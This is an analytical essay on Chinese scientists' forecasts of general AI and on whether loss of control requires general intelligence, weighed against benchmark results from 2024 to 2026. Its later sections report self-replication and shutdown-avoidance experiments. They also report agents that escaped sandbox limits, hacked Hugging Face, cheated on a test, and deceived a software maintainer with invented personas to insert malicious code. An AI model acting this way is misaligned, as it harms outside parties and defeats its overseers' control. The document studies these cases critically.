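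The paper's details are less convincing. Logogram points out that it uses "consciousness" both for the mental structure that lets people learn efficiently and for something that helps a machine escape control. This matters because Liu and colleagues want general AI to learn how to learn, partly so that it will develop a consciousness like ours, but they also list uncontrollable consciousness as a danger. They suggest using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best, to give machines human values. But they call this extremely difficult and conclude that only whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in a computer, would achieve it. The paper is good evidence that Huang took loss of control seriously before ChatGPT, but it has no workable plan to prevent it.

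Huang has since spoken about nearer dangers too. He distinguishes sudden risks, which frighten people as the first atomic bomb did, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. He puts the mass of poor text from large models in the second group. More broadly, he says AI frightens him because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people.

### From a pause to stronger shields

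In mid-2025 Huang still spoke of the 2023 pause letter, which he had signed, as a success. He claimed it was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models since then, including o1.

In the same interview, however, Huang said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences rather than slow development. Asked whether progress in capability conflicted with progress in safety, he referred to the Chinese word for "contradiction" (矛盾), which combines the characters for spear and shield. He said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp.

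Huang did not say that he had been wrong to support a pause, and his two views can be reconciled. A pause would give the people who make shields time to catch up. But if they can't catch up while the spear keeps getting sharper, he has to choose, and he now seems to choose development.

Huang's late date for general AI makes this choice easier to defend. Twenty years might be enough to work out how to interpret and control AI, but someone who expects general AI in three years would have much less reason to rely on defences that don't exist yet. The plan also needs money. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but he doubts this will happen. Logogram adds that BAAI, the academy he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. If the investment doesn't come, he would have reason, by his own argument, to reconsider slowing down.

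### What Zeng's survey found

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey that gives some evidence on whether this mixture of late dates and serious concern is common in China. Zeng and Sun defined strong AI as AI that reaches human level in every respect or exceeds it. Their 13 questions covered whether people could and should develop it, when it might arrive, whether it would endanger human existence and whether it could live in harmony with people.

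The questionnaire circulated online and through the messaging app WeChat between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid answers, 14 per cent were AI scholars and 15 per cent worked in AI development. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other professions. The sample also included 63 experts with honours from China's main AI and computing bodies. Since anyone could take part, and many people probably heard about the survey from someone they knew, the results do not represent Chinese scientists as a whole.

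The most common answer to the question about dates was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun also report that 89 per cent of respondents chose some date, including "after 2120", so this figure measures how many people expect strong AI eventually. They compare it with a 2018 survey by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which they say the 90 per cent mark fell around 2109 for AI researchers and 2118 for roboticists. They infer that Chinese respondents expect a somewhat longer wait. The figures cannot support this, because the 89 per cent includes people whose answer had no upper limit.

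About 68 per cent of all respondents thought strong AI would pose a risk to human existence, yet 77 per cent wanted people to develop it. Among the experts with honours, 72 per cent saw such a risk, but only about 5 per cent thought autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030. Another 21 per cent thought it would not exceed the level of a fruit fly by then. Even if everyone in the 5 per cent also saw the risk, about two thirds of these experts saw it without expecting human-level AI by 2030.

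In another survey, elite Chinese students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This may not conflict with the earlier result, because someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still think nuclear war is more likely to. But together the results show that a large majority can say yes to a question about existential risk without regarding it as a priority.

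Zeng and Sun argue that the ethical problems of strong AI need attention now even if it is a long way off, because nobody can guarantee that researchers will have solved them before it arrives. Zeng thinks solving them for superintelligence may take decades. If learning to control general AI takes 30 years, and Huang is right that general AI will arrive in the mid-2040s, researchers should have started around 2015.

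## What large models were said to be unable to do, and what they did from 2024 to 2026

Forecasts like Huang's depend partly on what large models cannot yet do. Much of the Chinese criticism on this point dates from 2023, and some of it is specific enough to check. *Brain in a Vat*, by Yuxi Ma, Chi Zhang and Zhu Songchun, has the longest list of weaknesses. It reviews tests that other researchers had given GPT-4 and its contemporaries by July 2023. It reports that the models did well in subjects where cramming helps, such as history and geography, and worse in subjects that require reasoning, such as mathematics and physics.

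They also warned that a large model's training data, which covers much of the internet, may include the questions in a published benchmark (a standard set of test problems). An outsider then can't tell whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it. The same warning applies to the much higher scores of 2026, so the best evidence comes from questions that testers keep private and problems that nobody had solved before.

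### Mathematics

In 2023 Microsoft researchers claimed that GPT-4 could solve a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yuxi Ma, Zhang and Zhu objected that the researchers had made the problem much easier, and showed how GPT-4 handled the original. The original problem asks for every function f on the positive numbers such that each x has exactly one y for which x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2. GPT-4 gave the right function, f(x) = 1/x, but its proof was wrong. The proof assumed without justification that f was continuous, and it drew a conclusion from comparing two equations that were the same except for the order of their terms. On the hardest problems in a standard collection, GPT-4 got about 29 per cent right on its own and 45 per cent with the best method researchers tried.

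Reasoning models brought the first big change. OpenAI's o1 scored 83 per cent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o, as the linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025) reports in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models actually get right?"). Large models reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad itself in July 2025.

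FrontierMath Tier 4 is harder. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days, and sometimes weeks. The best model in October 2025, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of 48, according to the Russian news site Newsinfo. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in January 2026. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent on a second version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Scores on the two versions are not exactly comparable, but the change of version probably does not explain most of the rise.

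In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. The model could not have memorised the answer, because nobody had found it. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000. The model also wrote its arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

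A much larger release followed on 6 October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had asked a model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published 722 manuscripts. Even if each manuscript had solved a different problem, the model would have solved fewer than one in five. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

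The claim that large models cannot reason mathematically was fair about GPT-4 but is wrong about the models of 2026. Memorised solutions no longer explain what they do, though Yi Ma's question of whether they understand why the logic has to hold remains open. Their success may not carry over to other subjects, because few other kinds of work can be checked as reliably as mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes.

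### Learning a rule from a few examples

Zhu's slogan "small data, big tasks" implies that large models are bad at learning from little evidence. The ARC-AGI puzzles test this kind of learning by showing the solver a few examples of how one picture changes into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new picture. *Brain in a Vat* reports that GPT-4 scored 12 per cent on a text version of the original puzzles.

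ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to those puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, also runs a competition in which systems must work without internet access. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part in December 2026 with open-source AI that scored 91.25 per cent, her team announced in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The previous year's winner had scored 24.03 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

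These results contradict the claim that large models can't learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, at least in puzzles of this kind. But the models first needed an enormous amount of training data, so if Zhu's objection is to needing that much data, it still stands.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two sets of puzzles as tests of "passive" intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to what Zhu asks of an agent. It puts the system in a simple turn-based game with no instructions or stated goal. The system has to find out what its actions do, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win.

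The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. On each level, the score is:

(human's actions / AI's actions)²

If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent, because the ratio of 10 to 100 is squared. The AI gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the human, and later levels count for more. A model that completed every level but needed 26 per cent more actions than the human would score about 63 per cent, so a score of 63 per cent does not necessarily mean that a model failed a third of the games.

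The scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and decides what it can remember. The main results, in per cent, are:

| 2026 | Model | Official harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
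| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two results come from the same model under different settings. The official July harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In the tests reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and had the software summarise the record when it grew too long, instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

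OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, who created the puzzles, largely accepted its case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general settings that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that people build for this test or that contain knowledge about it. An earlier experiment shows why. With a handwritten harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent in a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent in an unfamiliar one, because people had supplied the strategy. OpenAI's higher scores are fair evidence of what its model can do when it can remember what it has tried, since a memory setting supplies no strategy.

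ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. Zhu's claim that large models lack a model of the world is hard to reconcile with this, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

Part of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it only matched Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. When one game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre. The pattern also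 fits Zhu's comparison with a student and a pile of old exam papers. A new private test would show whether Astra has the same weakness.

### Cause and effect

Zhu says that large models have no mechanism for representing causes. The best evidence for this in 2023 came from a test called Corr2Cause, in which a model has to work out which causal conclusions follow from a description of how some variables are related. The test leaves out familiar subjects, so the model can't rely on having learned that smoking causes cancer.

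If A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other, and no other variable is involved, then A and C must both be causes of B. They would be correlated with each other if B caused them both or if one affected the other through B. When GPT-4 judged that a causal conclusion followed from such correlations, it was right only about 21 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Models improved after extra training on these questions, but failed again when researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

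ARC-AGI-3 tests a different causal skill. Corr2Cause tests what a model can infer from observations it is given, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 can press a button and see what happens. Causes are easier to discover this way, because the player knows that she pressed the button herself. Astra's results show that a large model can learn the causal rules of a simple game by acting in it, but not that it can work out whether a drug caused a patient's recovery, when many other things were happening at once and nobody can repeat the day without the drug. So Zhu is wrong if he means that large models cannot represent causes at all, but his doubts about open environments remain reasonable.

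### Other minds

Zhu's claim that every current large model fails completely at social intelligence goes further than his 2023 paper with Yuxi Ma and Zhang. In one of the paper's examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room. Michal moves the ring to box B, and Natalie comes back. Asked where she will look for the ring, ChatGPT correctly chose box A. In a second version, Natalie stays and sees Michal move the ring. ChatGPT still chose box A and said she hadn't seen him move it.

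The model had apparently learned how such stories usually go. One group of researchers cited in the paper concluded that large models have some ability to infer what others believe but rely on shallow shortcuts. Relying on shortcuts is a serious weakness in a system that advises people or negotiates for them, but it is not a complete failure. The evidence is also about the ChatGPT of 2023. To support the claim about "every current large model", Zhu would need to publish tests that the models of 2026 fail, preferably tests designed by someone outside BIGAI.

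### Bodies

The claim that large models lack physical skill has held up best. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play chess like an adult and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The models' greatest successes in 2026 are in proofs and programs, which fits this pattern.

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a national effort to close the gap. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. One robot, Xialan S02, is intended for offices and shopping centres and reportedly recognises emotions by tracking people's lips. The paper also describes mobile factory robots that could switch from building a sports car to building a truck. The government's targets don't show what the robots can do, and the paper recommends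 that the United States and its allies benchmark China's claims. Even Zhang Yaqin, who has reason to be optimistic, does not expect the breakthrough in physical AI until about 2031.

### Long tasks and reliability

Zhu also thinks that agents plan badly over long periods and don't check their results well enough for real production. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives some evidence from the company's own research. From March to October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

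METR, an American research organisation, sums up such results as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. By this measure, OpenAI's agents had a horizon of very roughly two to four hours on this work in October. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25 per cent of the time at writing certain kinds of code, so the horizon depends on which tasks the testers include. Testers can also measure a horizon only if their test has enough tasks that are too long for the model.

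A 46 per cent success rate can be useful when someone checks the work, but relying on unchecked results is dangerous. Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete only about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks without an error, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. The three mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew are an example, as none had been through a program that checks every step. Newer models aren't always better. Mowshowitz judged in December that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways (Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*).

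Zhu is right that agents are still unreliable on long tasks, and Zhang Bo is still partly right that models don't detect their own errors. But in seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. Anyone who thinks unreliability is a permanent limit of large models has to explain why it has decreased.

### Yuan Yulin's argument that text contains a world

Yuan Yulin, a language scholar at the University of Macau and Peking University, argues that large models can lead to general AI because text contains an approximate model of the world. Other Chinese scholars consider text too limited to produce intelligence.

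Yuan begins with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Yuan thinks ChatGPT is more like a prisoner in Plato's cave, who sees only the shadows of objects on a wall. The shadows' shapes and movements depend on the objects, so a prisoner who studied enough shadows could learn a good deal about the objects. Text is like these shadows because people wrote it after dealing with real things.

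To show how much can be learned from text, Yuan Yulin looked at the first 500 sentences containing the word "table" (桌子) in a Chinese corpus and picked out 33. From these, a reader can learn that tables have legs and sometimes drawers, that people make them of wood or stone, that a dog can eat the crumbs underneath, and that food ends up on the floor if someone kicks the table over. Yuan argues that a large model, which has no stomach, can similarly learn that hunger makes people tremble and that food ends it, much as someone born blind can learn that grass is green.

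This answers Yuxi Ma, Zhang and Zhu's claim that a model's words connect only to other words. The claim is true, but those connections carry information about the things the words refer to. Yuan's sentences show that the information is there, but not that a model extracts it. He already knew what a table was when he chose the 33 useful sentences from 500, and a model has to work without that knowledge.

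He also argues that a model that had learned only the form of language would mostly write falsehoods, whereas ChatGPT is mostly right. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that imitates mostly true text will often write something true. He cites a better test from 2024, in which GPT-4 had to predict how actions change the state of a simulated world, such as heating water until it boils. It was right about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that it was not a reliable simulator, while others replied that 60 per cent without special training suggested a partial model of the world.

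Yuan concedes that the model of the world in text is incomplete and sometimes distorted, and that some hallucination is inevitable because a large model chooses its words by probability. He also accepts recent evidence from neuroscience that people can think without language. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models cannot lead to general AI, endorsed that research. Yuan answers that text can record the results of thinking even if thinking does not happen in words. He still wants developers to train models on video too, since much human knowledge is never written down.

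Yuan was right that training on human text does not confine a model to words. Astra's performance in ARC-AGI-3 is in some ways better evidence for this than his own examples, because it could not have learned the rules of the private games from any text. Astra worked those rules out by acting, so Zhu was also right that an intelligent agent needs to try things. Neither of them predicted this combination of training on text and learning by acting.

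### Are these still large models?

A critic can reply that none of this vindicates scaling. The models of 2026 had extensive reinforcement learning, and many could also use tools, search through possible solutions or keep a memory. This reply is fair if the critic predicted that bigger models trained on more text would not be enough. The OpenAI scientist Noam Brown made a similar point about size. According to Yuan, Brown found that letting his poker program think for 20 seconds about each hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the two harnesses did not come from size either, since the model's weights were the same and only its memory had changed.

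Some critics' views held up better than others'. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers resembles the self-correcting loop that Yi Ma asked for. Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun correctly expected large models to need additions. But the additions they emphasised included bodies and live sensory input, and models improved at mathematics and puzzles without a robot body.

The reply is less useful to Zhu because he wants a designed architecture. The additions that worked were general methods, and Astra produced its own rules for each game. If Zhu counts any model with reinforcement learning as a new kind of system, his claim about large models no longer applies to the systems that companies sell. If he counts such models as large models, he has to accept their successes as evidence against him. Whichever definition he chooses, he has to apply it to later results too.

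A new model can also get too much credit for a discovery. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce OpenAI's solution to the Erdős problem. OpenAI's success may therefore have come from trying many problems or from better prompting. This is a good reason not to infer how fast models are improving from a single discovery. But it doesn't support the claim that large models cannot make such discoveries, because it implies that an older one could.

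### When "it doesn't really understand" is a fair reply

Another reply is that scores measure performance, not understanding. This reply is fair when it leads to a prediction. In a 2023 experiment, researchers replaced the words in logic puzzles about animals with meaningless labels but kept the logic the same, so that "the cow needs the bear" became something like "e14 needs e4". GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a statement followed fell from 79 to 69 per cent, and its score at working out a missing rule fell from 53 to 9. Yuxi Ma, Zhang and Zhu say that performance dropped nearly to the level of guessing, which exaggerates the first result but is about right for the second. A system that had grasped the logic would not have needed the familiar words. Natalie's ring and Ning's private games also support the reply, since performance fell when the problem stopped looking familiar.

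If lacking understanding means failing when the surface details of a problem change, then a model's continued success on new problems is evidence that it understands. A critic who accepts the failures as evidence should accept the successes too. Someone may still use "understanding" to mean an inner experience or a bodily connection to the world that no test could reveal. That is a respectable philosophical position, but test scores can't support or refute it, and it gives no reason to expect the model to fail at any particular task.

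Yuxi Ma, Zhang and Zhu similarly argue that no finite list of tasks can prove generality, since a system that isn't general after N tasks will not suddenly become general after one more. They conclude that a general agent must be able to perform infinitely many tasks. They are right that a long checklist is not the same as general ability. But nobody can watch an agent do infinitely many things, so their requirement, taken literally, would prevent anyone from showing that any system is general, including Tongtong. People judge one another's intelligence from a small sample, and the sensible test of a system is whether it does well on varied problems that its makers did not choose.

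### Testing the alternatives

BIGAI judges Tongtong by its own standards, so outsiders have little to compare with the scores of large models. ARC-AGI-3 would be a good first outside test. It requires no language and should favor an agent that can explore, set its own goals and recognize cause and effect. It would give Zhu's team a result that the team had not graded itself, though he could reasonably object that puzzle games leave out values and social understanding. Even a low score would be informative if Tongtong reached it with far less data than a large model uses.

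Brain-inspired systems need the same kind of test. A network that copies the brain's pulses may use less energy or forget less, but these advantages don't show that it is closer to general AI. The fairest comparison would be to give a brain-inspired system and a large model the same unfamiliar task and report how much data and computing power each used, including in training.

The best outside evidence for other methods comes from the ARC Prize competition. Faisal attributes the progress of 2026 to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle while working on it. Some Chinese scientists support similar ideas. Zhang Bo wants to combine neural networks with symbols, and Yi Ma objects to models that stop learning after training. The winning systems are open source and run offline, so others can check how they work. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the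 competition's winner scored 72.56 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its memory settings on.

Many of the embodied systems contain a large model, so they are not really alternatives to one. In 2023 China's industry ministry called for a robot "brain" based on large models. A centre in Beijing uses them to plan its robots' tasks, and buyers of the Xialan S02 choose which company's language model it runs on. Even the neuroscientist Pu Muming, who with Xu Bo criticised artificial networks for differing so much from the brain, says that a large language model "can serve as the brain of the robot". If such a robot succeeded where a chatbot had failed, the result would support Huang and Xu, who want to give large models bodies, more than Zhu, who wants to replace them.

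## Whether loss of control requires general intelligence

Large models can now prove new theorems, but they still make mistakes on long tasks and have little physical skill, so scientists can still disagree about whether these systems are general or ever will be. How much this disagreement matters for safety depends on whether people can lose control of a system that isn't general.

To get from "large models are a dead end" to "AI takeover is not a danger any time soon", someone needs three premises:

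1. To take over, an AI system would need general intelligence, understanding or goals of its own.
2. Large models lack these things, and scaling will not supply them.
3. Nothing else will supply them soon.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and the key words keep the same meaning throughout. Zhu Songchun's strict definition of general AI, for example, requires a system to set its own tasks and act on its own values. This makes it easier to argue that large models are not general, but harder to argue that only a general AI could take over, because a system might outwit people without meeting all his criteria.

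### Who holds these premises

Yao Xu and Zhang Ao, two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, hold in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the risk to human existence depends on somebody achieving general AI or even superintelligence, and that obstacles remain. They still recommend stronger technical safeguards and international cooperation, and they think that most of today's problems come from systems whose goals deviate from what people want.

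Zhu, Yi Ma, Pei Wang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Bo all accept at least part of the second premise, but none of them makes the whole argument in the statements described above. Zhu seems to come close, since the threats he discussed with Stuart Russell came from future general agents, but he did not say that only such agents could threaten humanity. He also rejects the third premise, because he believes his institute has already built a rudimentary general agent.

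Wang comes closer to accepting the first premise when he says that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee its safety, but he also thought general AI likely this century. Zeng and Zhang Bo reject the first premise for disasters short of takeover, because they think a machine's lack of understanding can itself cause such a disaster. Huang Tiejun, Tang Jie and Zhang Yaqin expect large models to become general with the right additions, so they do not hold the third premise either, although Huang and Zhang Yaqin don't expect general AI until about 2040. The views of Yi Ma and Xu Yingjin described above do not commit them to the first premise.

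### Capability without intelligence

In *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, gives separate meanings to the two characters in 智能, the Chinese word for intelligence. He uses 能 for capability, meaning what a system can do and how fast and how well it does it. He uses 智 for understanding, reasoning, judgement and the ability to correct oneself.

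Sun argues that many AI systems cause problems because they have high capability and low intelligence, not because they are too clever. The opposite mismatch is also possible, where a system talks impressively about complicated work it cannot do. He considers high capability with poor judgement more dangerous, because the system acts on its immature judgements. The danger also depends on the job, since a highly autonomous model that nobody can interpret may do little harm in a game but a great deal in a hospital or a court.

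This is a good argument against the first premise if the question is only whether a system can do harm. Losing control requires more, because people must also be unable to stop the system. Sun himself does not want "risk anxiety" to dominate Chinese legislation. He thinks many people commit a conjunction fallacy by imagining that bias, unemployment, leaks of private data and superintelligence will all occur together, when this is usually much less likely than any one of them. He is right about the probabilities, but safety planners want to know whether *at least one* of several routes leads to disaster, and that is at least as likely as the most likely route.

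*Rethinking the Singularity Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on ChatGPT* draws a related distinction between automatic operation and autonomy. It argues that people who expect machines to surpass us compare algorithms to human consciousness, and so mistake a machine's ability to run by itself for the human ability to direct oneself. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ChatGPT has a will, but something can be hard to stop without having a will. Influenza viruses, which neither understand nor want anything, keep spreading despite vaccines.

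However, a system that took over would have to plan around the people fighting it, which a virus cannot do. Deep Blue could plan this way within chess, where it anticipated its opponent's replies and beat the world champion without knowing what a king is. It is unclear whether a system could do the same in the wider world without something we would call understanding. If it could, a lack of understanding in large models would not rule out takeover. If understanding is necessary, a system that kept getting around people's countermeasures would be showing that it understood enough.

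### The self-replication experiments at Fudan

A system that can copy itself to other computers is harder to switch off, which is why Zhang Yaqin and several international statements treat self-replication as a red line. In 2024 OpenAI and Google reported that their models could do few of the tasks this requires. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two weaker models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They gave each model software for operating a computer, told it to replicate itself and did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

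Meta's model succeeded in five trials out of ten and Alibaba's in nine. Ten trials are too few to establish the success rates (Meta's could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent), but they show that both models could do it. In one failed trial, the system identified its own model program as a possible obstacle to the copy and shut it down, which ended the attempt. This is an example of Sun's mismatch, since the system was skilled enough to attempt the task but failed to recognise what it was shutting down.

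Pan and colleagues warned that if the world remained unaware of this risk, people would eventually lose control of AI systems, which would take over more computers and collude against humanity. Their experiment supports a much weaker conclusion, because the models copied themselves on researchers' instructions, on machines they already had access to, and nobody tried to stop them. In a further test of shutdown avoidance, the researchers arranged for the system to receive an order to replicate when someone tried to shut it down. Critics pointed out that most of the steps were routine work with files and programs, and that computer viruses have long copied themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed.

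The Fudan researchers were more cautious elsewhere, emphasising that their findings do not necessarily indicate an existential threat (AIwire, 2025). AIwire also describes a study from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt that challenges the idea of such a threat. It found that large models mostly rely on examples and instructions in the prompt and do not acquire genuinely new abilities. Even if that is true, the models in the Fudan experiment needed only an instruction to produce a running copy of themselves, so whether a system is dangerous depends partly on who instructs it.

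A larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion, and only models above a certain score on a general benchmark succeeded. So at least one ability that matters for control improved with scale, although there was no agreement that the models were general.

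The second study also weakens the objection that the models were only following instructions. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. But the researchers had built the scenario to see whether this could happen, so the result does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

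Neither study tested how well a company can protect its strongest model. The researchers chose mostly open models because a copy of a closed one would still depend on the company's servers. A closed model would have to steal its own weights to make an independent copy.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on very hard cybersecurity problems, with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions, looked for answers on other companies' systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says agents can now take dangerous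 actions "that no human directed".

The model mainly responsible was unreleased and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which did poorly at unfamiliar games on the official ARC-AGI-3 test in the same month. Its skill with computers was enough for it to break into another company, whether or not such a model counts as general.

The agents did not start with a goal of their own either. Their goal was to solve the problems OpenAI had given them, in the sense that they kept trying whatever seemed likely to work and rarely gave up on a problem they could not solve. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

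Part of the attack resulted from a mistake. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they had found it. They had read about the public version of the test, and OpenAI's version did not include this check. Many therefore continued the break-in for days, although it could not raise their score. This fits Zeng's picture of a machine that does harm through errors it does not notice.

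Other details fit Zeng's view less well. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but prioritized the solution. Another hesitated over whether it should harm real systems, and a third pressed it to go ahead. Zeng could say that these agents had only learned which words go with which situations. If so, a model can produce the correct moral objection and still not act on it, which would support his doubts about training models on human feedback. But it is hard to argue that the agents had no information about what they were doing.

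Some agents also stopped working on their own problems and began to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. It is debatable whether these counted as goals of their own, because the agents had started from an assigned problem and drifted away from it, unlike Zhu's person who notices the dirty dishes. The difference hardly mattered to the company whose computers they entered.

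The incident also shows why Wang's condition for safety is hard to meet. Although an evaluation does not change a model's weights, the agents' knowledge and resources both grew, because they left notes that other agents could read and kept gaining access to new machines.

OpenAI lost control only temporarily. An internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped the evaluation and quarantined the model's weights. People had failed to stop the agents for weeks mainly because they had not understood what was happening until then.

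Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the incident. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so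 they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it apparently did so because deception looked like a way to complete its task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended.

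Zhu claims that current large models fail completely at social intelligence. This agent failed to win the maintainer over, but it had worked out who decided whether to accept the code and what might sway that person. People who are much better at reading others also fail to deceive a careful reviewer.

AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish how far the agent knew that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise. If it thought it was in an exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence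 of how it would treat people outside one, though the maintainer was a real person either way.

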